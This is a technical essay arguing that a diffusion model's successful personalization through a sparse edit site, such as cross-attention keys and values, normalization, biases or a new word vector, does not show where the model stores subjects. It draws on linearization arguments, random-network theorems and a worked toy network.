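# Why a sparse parameter change that teaches a subject does not show where a diffusion model stores subjects

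## How a diffusion model is taught a subject, and what it could mean to store one

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Imagen and FLUX. Such a model can draw dogs of many breeds, but it cannot draw a particular user's dog, because that dog was not in its training pictures and no description captures it closely enough. Personalization teaches a pretrained model a subject like this (one particular person, animal or object) from a handful of photographs. The pretrained model before personalization is called the base model.

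Personalizing a diffusion model does not require changing all its weights. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, taught Stable Diffusion individual pets and household objects from as few as four photographs. They trained about 3% of the weights, all in the cross-attention layers, through which the text prompt influences the image, plus the vector for one new word. The model could then draw the user's dog in new ways, such as wearing sunglasses. This result does not show that the model stores subjects in those weights, though some papers come close to that conclusion. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, searched for weights whose change alone produces a given subject, and described the search as a study of how the model "memorizes subjects in its parameter space". *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion*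 (2026) credited Kumari and colleagues with showing that text-driven edits "primarily operate through the cross-attention layers".

The experiment supports only the narrower claim that changing those weights is enough to add a dog. This can be true even if the weights played no part in drawing dogs before the change.

### The denoising loss

Most of these models work on a compressed image. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture and restores it, turns a photograph into a smaller array $z_0$. Training then mixes in a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$:

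$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow a fixed schedule, so that the step $t$ determines how much of the picture survives. The network takes in the noisy array, the step and an encoding $c$ of the caption, and predicts the noise. Its loss, in the form given by Li and Zhu (2026), in *Diffu-LoRA*, is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, w(t)\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

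Here $\theta$ denotes all the network's parameters and $w(t)$ an optional weight on each step. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. The autoencoder then expands the result to full size.

The loss depends on $\theta$ only through the output, so it does not take into account which parameters produce an improvement. If an experimenter freezes all parameters outside a chosen set, training will lower the loss by changing only that set. The location of the change then reflects the experimenter's choice before training.

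### The parts that an edit can touch

Early versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image array through several resolutions and then enlarges it again. A separate text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors. This encoder often comes from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar vectors.

The words reach the picture through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) built into the U-Net. Let $f$ be the image features and $c$ the text vectors. Three weight matrices turn them into queries, keys and values:

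$$Q = W_Q f, \qquad K = W_K c, \qquad V = W_V c$$

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

The layer compares each image patch's query with every word's key. The softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one ($d$ is only a scaling factor), and each patch receives the average of the words' values, weighted accordingly. With the prompt "a dog on a beach", the weight is mostly on "dog" for the patches where the dog will appear, so they receive mainly that word's value vector.

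Keys and values therefore do different jobs. Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, call the keys a "Where" pathway and the values a "What" pathway, and base their personalization method, Perfusion, on this difference. To teach the model a teddy bear named Hugsy, they fixed Hugsy's keys to those of the ordinary word "teddy" and learned new values and a word vector for it. *ConceptSplit* (2025) also trains only the values, because changing the keys left the attention maps scattered and noisy. The survey by Hua, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Attention in Diffusion Model*, similarly associates queries and keys with structure, and values with colour, texture and shape.

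The U-Net also has self-attention layers, where the queries, keys and values all come from the image, which lets the network keep distant regions consistent. Convolutional layers compute local patterns. Normalization layers rescale the activations and, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes, also feed in the current step. Biases, a tiny share of the parameters, are constants that a layer adds to its output.

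Newer models mostly replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the image into tokens and passes them through a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains attention, a feed-forward layer (a small network that processes each token separately) and adaptive normalization. The last of these rescales and shifts a hidden state $z$ as

$$\hat z = (1+\gamma)\,\text{LayerNorm}(z) + \beta$$

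where, as *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) sets out, a small network computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the step and the text or class label. A prompt can thus influence the picture without passing through attention at all. In the comparisons of *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), which introduced the architecture, a version of this normalization outperformed cross-attention as a way of feeding in such information.

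Most leading models no longer use separate cross-attention. According to *TIDE* (2026), most join text and image tokens into one sequence and let every token attend to every other. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) notes that in some blocks of FLUX, text and image also share the same query, key and value matrices. These blocks have no key and value weights reserved for text, so the claim that a model stores its subjects in the cross-attention keys and values does not directly apply to them.

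### Teaching one dog

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard procedure. The user supplies three to five photographs of a dog, all captioned "a V* dog". V* is the identifier token, a rare word that comes to stand for this dog, and "dog" is the class noun. An ordinary word such as "special" works badly as an identifier because training must first detach it from its old meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" can also fail because the software may split it into single letters, which have strong associations.

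Training then continues on these few photographs with the denoising loss. In DreamBooth's version of the loss, the model predicts the clean image $x$ rather than the noise used in the formula above. This makes little difference because the two squared errors differ by the factor $\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$, which the weight $w(t)$ can absorb.

Left to itself, this training damages the model in two ways. The word "dog" begins to mean the user's dog, a problem known as language drift, and the poses in new pictures snap to those in the photographs. DreamBooth counters both with a prior-preservation loss. Before training starts, the base model draws up to about a thousand pictures for the prompt "a dog", and the procedure then minimizes

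$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, w_t \lVert \hat{x}_\theta(z_t, c) - x \rVert^2 + \lambda\, w_{t'} \lVert \hat{x}_\theta(z'_{t'}, c_{\text{pr}}) - x_{\text{pr}} \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

The left-hand term is the loss on the user's photographs. The right-hand term keeps the model close to the dog images it generated before this training, $x_{\text{pr}}$, under the plain caption $c_{\text{pr}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. About a thousand training steps with $\lambda = 1$ are enough, and they take about five minutes on one data-centre GPU. Ruiz and colleagues got the closest likenesses by training all layers, so the original procedure does not single out any part of the model. Later methods kept the procedure but restricted training to an edit site, a set of parameters that may change while the rest stay frozen.

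A model that learns a new dog from photographs also draws on what it already knew about dogs. Ruiz and colleagues taught Imagen five subjects with the right class noun, with a wrong one and with none, and the likeness scores, on a scale explained below, were 0.744, 0.454 and 0.303. A backpack whose caption called it a "can" sometimes came out cylindrical. The model also learned a cat from four frontal photographs and could then draw it from behind, so it must have filled in the cat's back from what it had already learned about cats. Training seems to add something like a correction to the model's existing knowledge of the class, and the parameters that carry the correction need not be the ones that carry that knowledge.

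### Image alignment and text alignment

Researchers usually judge the result with two scores, image alignment and text alignment. Image alignment measures likeness to the subject. It is the average cosine similarity between an image encoder's vectors for the generated pictures and its vectors for the real photographs. The score is called CLIP-I when the encoder is CLIP, and the DINO score when the encoder is DINO, which was trained on images without labels. Ruiz and colleagues prefer the DINO score because CLIP's training gives it little ability to distinguish, for example, two different yellow clocks. Text alignment, or CLIP-T, is the cosine similarity between a generated picture and its prompt in the space that CLIP shares between images and words. In the DreamBooth tests, real photographs reach a DINO score of 0.774, and DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion reaches 0.668.

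A model can get a high image score by learning what the dog looks like or just by memorizing the photographs. A model that reproduced its training pictures whatever the prompt would score very well, since the usual references are those same pictures. The DreamBooth experiments contain a mild case of this problem. When Ruiz and colleagues left out the prior-preservation loss, the DINO score rose from 0.684 to 0.712 and CLIP-I from 0.815 to 0.828. But the pictures became less varied, and other members of the class came to look more like the subject (their similarity to it rose from 0.493 to 0.664). Text alignment hardly changed, from 0.308 to 0.306, so it does not detect every kind of damage either.

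Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation*, followed the scores through a DreamBooth training run. The DINO score stayed nearly flat when measured against the training photographs, even after the model had completely overfitted, but it tracked text alignment much more closely when measured against other photographs of the same subject. They therefore assembled 15 photographs of each of 20 subjects, five for training and ten for testing. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models*, observe that across the field, methods with strong fidelity tend to replicate the subject and neglect the prompt.

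Ranking edit sites by image score alone could put first the site whose edit best copies the training images. Textual Inversion, which trains only the new word's vector, scored below DreamBooth on CLIP-I in tests by Ruiz and colleagues (0.780 against 0.803), but above it on a similar CLIP measure in tests by Kumari and colleagues (0.827 against 0.776). Kumari and colleagues suspect overfitting, because Textual Inversion's text alignment was far lower than DreamBooth's.

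### Four claims about a site

Write $S$ for the edit site, $\theta$ for the parameters of the base model and $\delta_S$ for the change that training made, which is zero everywhere outside $S$. Someone who says that the model keeps its dogs in $S$ might mean any of the following:

1. Location of the change: training altered $S$ and nothing else.
2. Sufficiency: some change confined to $S$ makes the model depict the new subject.
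3. Normal role: in the base model, $S$ contributes to pictures of subjects that the model can already draw.
4. Storage: $S$ holds the details that make one subject different from another, and does not merely select them or route them to the right place.

The experimenter determines the location of the change by freezing the other parameters. A successful experiment shows that the chosen site is sufficient, meaning that there is a $\delta_S$ for which the model with parameters $\theta + \delta_S$ draws the V* dog. This is a real finding, since some sites might have failed. But sufficiency is relative to a standard of success, and a site whose image score comes from copying is sufficient only for copying. A site's normal role is a property of the model at $\theta$ and does not depend on $\delta_S$.

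Textual Inversion shows that changing a parameter can be sufficient to teach a model a subject even when that parameter played no part in how the model normally draws. It teaches the model the dog by training only the identifier's vector, with every other parameter frozen. If the identifier is a newly added word, the base model drew all its pictures without that vector, so it could not have stored dogs there.

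The key and value weights were plainly at work in the base model, and they very probably have a normal role there. We can infer this from the architecture, since the prompt reaches the image through these weights in a U-Net with cross-attention. We could have made that inference before anyone taught the model a new subject, and the success of the teaching does not strengthen it.

Weights can play a part in how a model normally generates a subject without storing that subject. Scrambling the key weights of a U-Net would presumably stop it from putting dogs where the prompt specifies, even if other weights still held every detail of a dog's appearance. The value projections are a harder case because, as the "What" pathway, they seem more likely to hold content. Tewel and colleagues treat them as an extended latent space of compact codes from which the rest of the network produces the image.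 Such a code might describe a dog's markings, or it might equally well point to markings that later layers can already draw. The size of the code does not settle which, because the roughly 100 kilobytes Perfusion needs per subject is tiny compared with the full model but enough for a small compressed photograph.

The inference also generalizes from one new dog to all the dogs in the original training data. Even if $\delta_S$ contained everything distinctive about the user's dog, the details of those earlier dogs could be elsewhere, just as a library may put this year's acquisitions in an annex only because it has free shelves.

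Researchers who study language models have faced the same problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that a successful edit does not by itself show that the edited component was necessary or the best choice. Wang and Veitch (2025) concluded in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a successful edit is "little to no evidence" that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

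### Why undoing the edit is not a test of necessity

If we return $S$ to its original values in the personalized model and prompt it again for a V* dog, it no longer generates the user's dog. This result might seem to strengthen the case by showing that $S$ was necessary.

It does not, because

$$(\theta + \delta_S) - \delta_S = \theta$$

Undoing the edit to $S$ restores the base model, which could not draw this dog. The same would happen with any edit site, including one picked at random. The dog disappears with probability 1 whether or not $S$ stores subjects, so seeing it disappear should not change one's opinion about the base model.

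Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product of two slim matrices, giving $W_0 + UV$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, this trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Li and Zhu start one of the two factors at zero, so the addition has no effect until training begins. They save the result for each subject as a separate file, which can be loaded over a shared base model on demand. Unloading a dog's file removes that dog from the model, but this doesn't show how $W_0$ takes part in drawing other dogs.

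The undo test also doesn't show that $S$ plays no part in drawing ordinary dogs. The model still draws them well after the reset, but the reset restores the old values of $S$ rather than disabling it, so those values contribute whatever they did before.

A reset can be informative when training has changed several parts at once. Kumari and colleagues trained the vector for V* along with the key and value weights. Restoring only those weights would leave a half-edited model whose output nobody could predict. Its output would show how much that particular edit relied on the vector and how much on the weights, but not whether $S$ has a normal role. To find that out, an experimenter has to intervene on $S$ in the base model, using subjects that model can already draw, and check whether the intervention damages those subjects more than the rest of the picture.

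## Theory: why many different parameter subsets can learn the same thing

If one part of a network can learn a new subject, many other parts usually can too. A model has hundreds of millions of parameters, most of them affect the picture in some way, and adding one subject, such as a particular dog, is a small change. For small changes, elementary calculus shows which subsets of parameters will work. For larger ones, theorems about networks with random weights show that training a small share of the parameters can be enough to teach a great deal to a network that had learned nothing before.

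### The first-order argument

For a diffusion model, each test case is a prompt together with a noisy image array and a step, and the output is the predicted noise. Stacking the outputs for all the test cases gives one long vector $f(\theta)$, and $z$ is the change in this vector that the user wants. Where the prompt mentions the V* dog, $z$ is the predictions that would produce the user's dog minus the base model's predictions. Everywhere else $z$ is zero, because the model's other pictures should stay the same.

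Let $J_S$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters in the edit site $S$. It has one row for each output number and one column for each parameter. For a small edit $\delta_S$,

$$f(\theta + \delta_S) \approx f(\theta) + J_S\,\delta_S$$

so the edit succeeds, to first order, when

$$J_S\,\delta_S = z$$

This is a system of linear equations. Suppose there are $m$ of them and $J_S$ has rank $m$, which means the site can move all $m$ outputs independently. Then a solution exists for every $z$, and the solutions form a family with $|S| - m$ dimensions, where $|S|$ is the number of parameters in the site. With a thousand equations and a million parameters, that family has 999,000 dimensions. Another site of the same size and rank has its own, equally large family.

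The equations describe how the outputs would respond if $S$ changed, and they can be true even if the current values of $S$ don't store any information about dogs.

Among the solutions at a site, one is the shortest. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) derives it with the pseudo-inverse, $\delta_S = J_S^{\dagger} z$. When the site can move all the outputs independently, the squared length of this edit is

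$$\lVert \delta_S \rVert^2 = z^\top K_S^{-1} z, \qquad K_S = J_S J_S^\top$$

The matrix $K_S$ is the site's neural tangent kernel. Each entry measures how much a change in $S$ that raises one output also raises another. The larger a site's kernel, the shorter the edit needed for the same effect. The kernels of separate layers add up, so enlarging a site never lengthens its shortest edit.

*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) applies this sum to infinitely wide networks, where training any single layer brings the training error to zero. In networks of realistic size, layers with very small kernels would probably learn much more slowly than the others.

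*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning stays close to this first-order approximation when a penalty keeps the parameters near their starting values, and it uses the kernel to help choose which parameters to tune. When the approximation holds, ranking sites by how well they learn is largely the same as ranking them by leverage. It may not hold for personalization, since DreamBooth has no such penalty.

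The phrase "few constraints" needs qualifying. For a 512-by-512 picture, early versions of Stable Diffusion predict 16,384 numbers at each step, so five photographs at a thousand steps give about 82 million equations. That is more than the number of weights Kumari and colleagues trained, so an exact solution should not be expected. But a user needs only a good likeness, and predictions for the same photograph at neighbouring steps are closely related, so there are presumably far fewer independent constraints than equations.

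### Random subsets of parameters

One way to estimate that smaller number is to train a network inside a random subspace, so that all its parameters move together along a few random directions. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced this method and defines a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of directions that reaches a chosen level of performance. The method rests on the same count of equations. In a space of $D$ parameters, $m$ independent equations leave a solution set of dimension $D - m$, and a random subspace of $d$ dimensions will generally meet that set once $d \geq m$. Zhang (2026) notes in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* that networks with hundreds of thousands of weights can sometimes learn through only hundreds or thousands of such directions.

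An edit site is a less favourable case than a random subspace because it is aligned with the parameter axes. Structure along those axes can make an intersection more or less likely, which is partly why the 2018 paper randomized the orientation. A large number of parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that a given site will work.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested subspaces that lie along the parameter axes, where only selected individual parameters can change. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on eleven tasks, with a thousand training examples each, and trained only randomly chosen entries of the attention layers' query and value matrices. In a model with 13 billion parameters, training 0.001% of the parameters gave an average score of 75.15, against 75.82 for training all of them. In the smallest model, with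 125 million parameters, the same restriction lowered the average more, from 62.36 to 57.03.

When fewer parameters were trained, they had to move further and needed a larger learning rate. The formula for the shortest edit explains why. If a random fraction $p$ of the parameters has a kernel of about $pK$, where $K$ is the kernel of the whole set, the shortest edit is $1/\sqrt{p}$ times as long, or about 32 times when $p$ is one in a thousand. Xu and Zhang proved related results for linear regression.

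The choice of subset still mattered. When Xu and Zhang trained whole columns of the matrices instead of scattered entries, accuracy was lower and fell faster as the selection shrank. They also don't expect such sparse selections to be enough for a task as hard as pretraining. Their experiments covered text tasks and image classification, but the results show that a pretrained network can learn through parameters that nobody chose for what they store.

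### When a site fails

A site fails if no combination of its columns in $J_S$ gives $z$. First-order training can then get no closer to $z$ than its projection onto the changes that the site can produce. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* gives this projection for full fine-tuning. A LoRA site can reach only part of the space that full fine-tuning can reach, because its two slim matrices allow fewer weight changes.

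The biases in an attention layer show how much position matters. Adding a constant vector $b$ to every key raises all of a query's scores by the same amount, $q \cdot b$. The softmax ignores a shift common to all its inputs, so in standard attention the key bias has no effect on the output. Every one of its columns in $J_S$ is zero, and no amount of training there will teach the model a dog. Query biases do slightly better. According to *BEFT* (2025), a paper on tuning language models through their biases, they have little effect because the attention weights are usually so concentrated that the softmax hardly responds to small changes. A value bias passes straight through, since the attention weights $a$ sum to one:

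$$a(V + b_v) = aV + b_v$$

All three biases can have the same number of parameters and yet differ greatly in leverage.

The edit must also leave other prompts unaffected, so leverage is not enough by itself. A value bias adds the same vector for every prompt, so it can favour the V* dog only if later layers respond to that vector differently depending on the prompt. A bias on the network's final output has no layers after it, so it shifts every picture equally.

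A third kind of failure occurs when a site can reach $z$ in principle, but small changes there have so little effect that the edit must be very large. The linear approximation is then unreliable, and the edit may have side effects that $J_S$ did not predict.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The example is a network with two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

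$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

$$\text{output} = (h_1 + h_3,\; h_2)$$

The input $A = (1,0)$ stands for something the network already depicts correctly, and its output is $(1,0)$. The input $V = (0,1)$ stands for the prompt with the new identifier, and its output is $(0,1)$. The goal is to move the output for $V$ to $(0.5, 1)$ while keeping the output for $A$ at $(1,0)$.

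Four different edits achieve this, each changing a single number by 0.5. The table gives the first output for $A$, $V$ and two other inputs. The second output equals $x_2$ in every case.

| Edit | $A$ | $V$ | $(0,\,0.5)$ | $(0,\,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base network) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight from $x_2$ to $h_1$, from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Weight from $h_2$ to the first output, from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
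| Bias of $h_3$, from −1 to −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gain on $x_2$ in $h_3$, from 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Bias of the first output, from 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The bias edit in the last row fails. It gives $V$ the right value but moves $A$ from 1 to 1.5, because an output bias shifts the output equally for both inputs. A shift of 0.25 minimizes the squared error but leaves both outputs wrong by 0.25.

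Deleting units from the base network shows what they did before any edit. Deleting $h_1$ changes the output for $A$ from $(1,0)$ to $(0,0)$, so this unit normally helps depict $A$. Deleting $h_3$ changes neither output, since $h_3$ is zero for both inputs. Yet an edit at either unit is enough to teach $V$, and the two edits are the same size. An experimenter could teach $V$ by training only the bias of $h_3$, but would be wrong to conclude that the base network stored anything about $A$ or $V$ in that unit. Research on language models has found similar routes, known as dormant pathways, which carry no signal until someone intervenes on them.

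Deleting $h_3$ after its bias has changed returns $V$ to $(0,1)$. A deletion test on the edited network would therefore single out $h_3$, even though it contributed nothing to either output before the edit.

The four successful edits also combine. Changing all four numbers by 0.125 each gives $V$ exactly 0.5 and leaves $A$ unchanged. This joint edit has length 0.25, half that of each single edit, which matches the formula for the shortest edit.

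The edits agree on $A$ and $V$ but not on the other two inputs in the table. Similarly, in a real model, edits at two sites may fit the training photographs equally well but produce different images of the dog in a new pose. This difference is a good reason to prefer one site over another, but it shows how the edits generalize, not what either site stored beforehand.

The example also shows that training can miss a solution that exists. At $V$, the inputs to the ReLUs of $h_1$ and $h_3$ are exactly zero, where ReLU has a kink and passes on an increase but not a decrease. Common software sets the derivative at the kink to zero, so gradient descent would move only the weight from $h_2$ to the first output. Training the bias of $h_3$ alone would make no progress, although a solution lies only 0.5 away. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) describes a similar problem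 in random subspaces, where training may fail to find a solution even if the subspace is large enough to contain one, depending for example on the learning rate.

### Training only the normalization parameters

The hand-made network has a unit that happens to be idle. Experiments on random networks go further, because there no part holds anything learned.

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the batch normalization parameters of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalization standardizes each feature over a batch of images, then multiplies it by a trainable scale $\gamma$ and adds a trainable shift $\beta$. All the other parameters, including those of the output layer, stayed at their random starting values.

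In a network with 110 layers, these parameters made up 8,300 of 1.7 million, or 0.48%. Training only them brought accuracy to 69.5%, compared with 10% for guessing and 93.3% for training everything. The result depended heavily on the size of the frozen network. With 14 layers, accuracy was 48%. It rose to 73% when Frankle and colleagues made those layers 32 times wider, and to 82% when they used 866 layers at the original width. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a 200-layer network had the right class among its top five guesses 32% of the time.

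The frozen filters had never processed a photograph, the scales started at random values, and the shifts started at zero, so no part of the starting network could have stored information about dogs. Training only the normalization parameters was still enough for the network to tell dogs from ships far better than chance.

Frankle and colleagues then trained two randomly chosen parameters in each channel instead of the scale and shift. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower, and matching the two normalization parameters took 8 to 16 random ones per channel. The advantage comes from position, since a scale controls an entire feature while a single filter weight adjusts only a small part of one. One set of parameters can therefore clearly outperform a random set of the same size even in a network that stores nothing, so such an advantage alone does not show where a diffusion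 model stores a subject.

Training worked partly by switching features off. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the trained scales were within 0.01 of zero, and setting them to zero did not affect accuracy.

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved that such tuning can reproduce any fully connected ReLU network exactly, if the frozen random network is large enough. Their construction replaces one target layer, with a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W^*$, by two random layers. The first expands $d$ numbers to $d^2$ and the second reduces them to $d$ again:

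$$W_2\,\text{ReLU}(\Gamma_1 W_1 x + \beta_1) + \beta_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are random and frozen, and $\Gamma_1$ is a diagonal matrix of trainable scales. A large enough shift $\beta_1$ makes every input to the ReLU positive, so that the ReLU has no effect, and $\beta_2 = -W_2\beta_1$ cancels the shift afterwards. It remains to choose the scales so that

$$W_2\,\Gamma_1 W_1 = W^*$$

This gives $d^2$ linear equations in $d^2$ unknown scales. Giannou and colleagues showed that for random weights the system has a unique solution with probability 1. This is the same kind of counting as in the first-order argument, except that the equations here are exact.

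To copy a network of width $d$ and depth $l$, the random network must be twice as deep, with width $d^2$ in every other layer. A narrower random network also works if it has skip connections, which carry inputs past some layers, but it must be much deeper. In both versions, the total number of parameters grows like $d^3 l$, compared with $d^2 l$ in the target. The number of trained parameters is about the same as in the target, so the trained part is small only in comparison with the frozen network around it.

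Burkholz (2024), in *Batch Normalization Is Sufficient for Universal Function Approximation in CNNs*, extended the result to convolutional networks. To reproduce a layer with 64 channels and 3-by-3 filters, the wide random layer needs 36,801 channels. Burkholz built such networks by solving the equations directly, and a copy of a target network with 94.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 94.1%. Training the normalization parameters from scratch with gradient descent reached only 90.35%, even though the network had enough random features to represent a target with at least 94% accuracy.

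Burkholz also points out that these scales and shifts are formally redundant in an ordinary network, because the preceding weights and biases can absorb them. Doubling a feature's scale has the same effect as doubling all the weights that compute it. A change to the normalization parameters and a change to the convolutional weights can therefore produce models that behave identically on every input, so no test of behaviour could show which parameters changed. The equivalence does not carry over directly to the adaptive normalization of diffusion transformers, where the scale varies with the step and the prompt.

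### Training only biases

Adjusting only the biases can be enough to fit a function, even though a bias does not multiply anything. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and random frozen weights. For any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, any error tolerance and any probability below 1, there is a width at which such a network can, with that probability, match the function within the tolerance through its hidden biases alone.

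The proof works by selecting units from a random network. If the network is wide enough, some of its units will by chance be close to those of a network that computes the desired function, and very negative biases silence the rest. The widths in the proof are enormous, and Williams and colleagues present it as an existence result, not as a guide to how large a network must be.

In practice far fewer units were enough. A network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image classification tasks, including handwritten digits and several other scripts, using the same random weights throughout and a separate set of biases for each task. Each set had 32,000 biases, while the fully trained network of the same size had about 25 million parameters. Accuracy was similar to the fully trained network's on most tasks and significantly worse on one, a set of Japanese characters.

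After this training, groups of hidden units had become selective, varying strongly on the images of one task and little on the others. The weights into those units were random and the same for all seven tasks, so the selectivity came from the learned biases. A researcher who saw only the trained network might think such a group was where the network had always stored that task's script. Williams and colleagues caution that a selective unit is not necessarily useful for the task.

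They also compared two ways of learning on identical random weights: adjusting the biases, and only switching units on or off. On handwritten digits, these reached 93.4% and 91.9% accuracy, respectively. Their sets of active units overlapped more than chance would predict, but less than the sets from two runs of the switching method. The training method therefore affected which units were active, even with the same frozen weights and the same task.

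Training only the biases can also fail. Williams and colleagues tried to train recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, to produce a particular oscillation. Bias training failed when the frozen random recurrent weights were too small, whereas training the weights worked regardless of their initial scale. Whether training a given subset of parameters is enough therefore depends on the parameters left frozen.

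Similar theory exists for other sites. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves a universal approximation result for soft prompts (input vectors that need not correspond to any word) in transformers whose weights are all random. This is the theoretical counterpart of Textual Inversion, which also learns input vectors. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) studies how LoRA can turn a frozen network into a different target network when the frozen network has at least as many layers as the target.

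### The contribution of the frozen parameters

All of these results depend heavily on the frozen part of the network. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of hidden neurons that could learn while the rest stayed random. In one two-layer case with five input dimensions and a poorly matched random start, making 4.1% of the neurons trainable gave 90% of the possible improvement in the paper's theoretical error bound. In its experiments on deeper networks, adding more frozen random neurons lowered the training loss even with the number of trainable neurons fixed.

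Zhang's theorem separates the two contributions. Suppose that $M$ numbers may differ from one target function to another, and that a fixed linear rule turns them into all $P$ parameters of a network. For functions of $d$ inputs with smoothness $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1), the best achievable worst-case error shrinks in proportion to

$$(P \cdot \min\{M, P\})^{-\alpha/d}$$

Even with $M$ fixed at four, the error goes to zero as the network grows. The four numbers identify the function, and the shared network computes the function's values from them. This requires unlimited numerical precision, because a single number may need very many digits. Zhang also does not claim that training would find the right four numbers. But the result shows why the small size of an edit is little evidence of where a picture's details come from.

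### What the theorems leave open for a pretrained image generator

None of these theorems establishes that a particular site in Stable Diffusion or FLUX can learn a particular dog. They guarantee success for networks that are wide or deep enough, but a pretrained generator's size is fixed. They also mostly concern random weights, while a generator's weights have been trained extensively, which may make a site more or less useful than the theory suggests. Giannou and colleagues list fine-tuning trained networks and extending the results to transformers as open problems. Experiments on pretrained networks help only partly. For example, *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) covers only classification and does not examine diffusion transformers.

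The theorems also assume that the target function is known. In personalization, it must be inferred from a few photographs, and training a site that can represent the right function may still produce one that copies the photographs. The theorems don't show that editing a site of limited size will preserve the model's other outputs, either.

They do not refute storage claims either. The cross-attention weights of a pretrained model may well hold details of the subjects in its training data. What matters is how much a successful edit should raise anyone's confidence that they do. By Bayes' rule, the odds of storage change by the factor

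$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid S \text{ stores subjects})}{P(\text{success} \mid S \text{ does not store subjects})}$$

If training most sites would have worked anyway, this factor is close to 1 and the experiment is very weak evidence. The results on random networks show that the denominator can be high, because training works there even though the sites store nothing. How high it is in a pretrained generator has to be estimated by training other sites in the same kind of model, as DiffFit does when it fine-tunes diffusion transformers mainly through biases and added scale factors.

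## Personalization experiments: the different sites that have each taught a subject

Researchers have taught pretrained image generators new subjects through many sites. Wei and colleagues count more than 180 methods for personalizing diffusion models in two years. If a successful edit showed where a model stores its subjects, these experiments would show that it stores them in the word vectors, the attention layers, weights that hardly affect the picture, and parts that the base model does not have. The quality of the evidence varies a lot, and some of the best-known experiments changed two sites at once.

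### The new word alone, or the whole network

Textual Inversion has the smallest edit site because it changes only the vector for V*. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, this vector has 768 numbers, about one for every 1.1 million weights in the U-Net. Kumari and colleagues initialized it with the vector for the class noun, such as "dog", and trained it for 5,000 steps.

Textual Inversion can capture a rough likeness of a subject but usually not a close one. Shrestha, Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected published scores on the DreamBooth subjects in *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks*. On the same base model, Textual Inversion has a DINO score of 0.569 and DreamBooth has 0.668. *Stencil* (2025) describes Textual Inversion as weak on identity and on composing scenes, and *MINDiff* (2025) adds that it converges slowly.

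DreamBooth, at the other extreme, trains the whole U-Net, about 860 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It serves mainly as the baseline against which smaller sites are compared.

### Cross-attention keys and values

In Custom Diffusion, Kumari and colleagues train the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, together with the vector for V*, for 250 steps. They chose these matrices because no other weights in the U-Net take the text as input, and because the cross-attention layers changed most when they trained the whole U-Net. To protect the ordinary meaning of "dog", they also train on 200 real photographs with captions similar to the prompt. The method also randomly resizes the user's photographs and adds matching phrases such as "far away" or "close up" to their captions.

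The comparison below covers nine sets of photographs (a barn, two pets and six objects), with 1,000 generated pictures for each. Both scores are CLIP similarities.

| What training changed | Text alignment | Image alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for V* only (Textual Inversion) | 0.670 | 0.827 |
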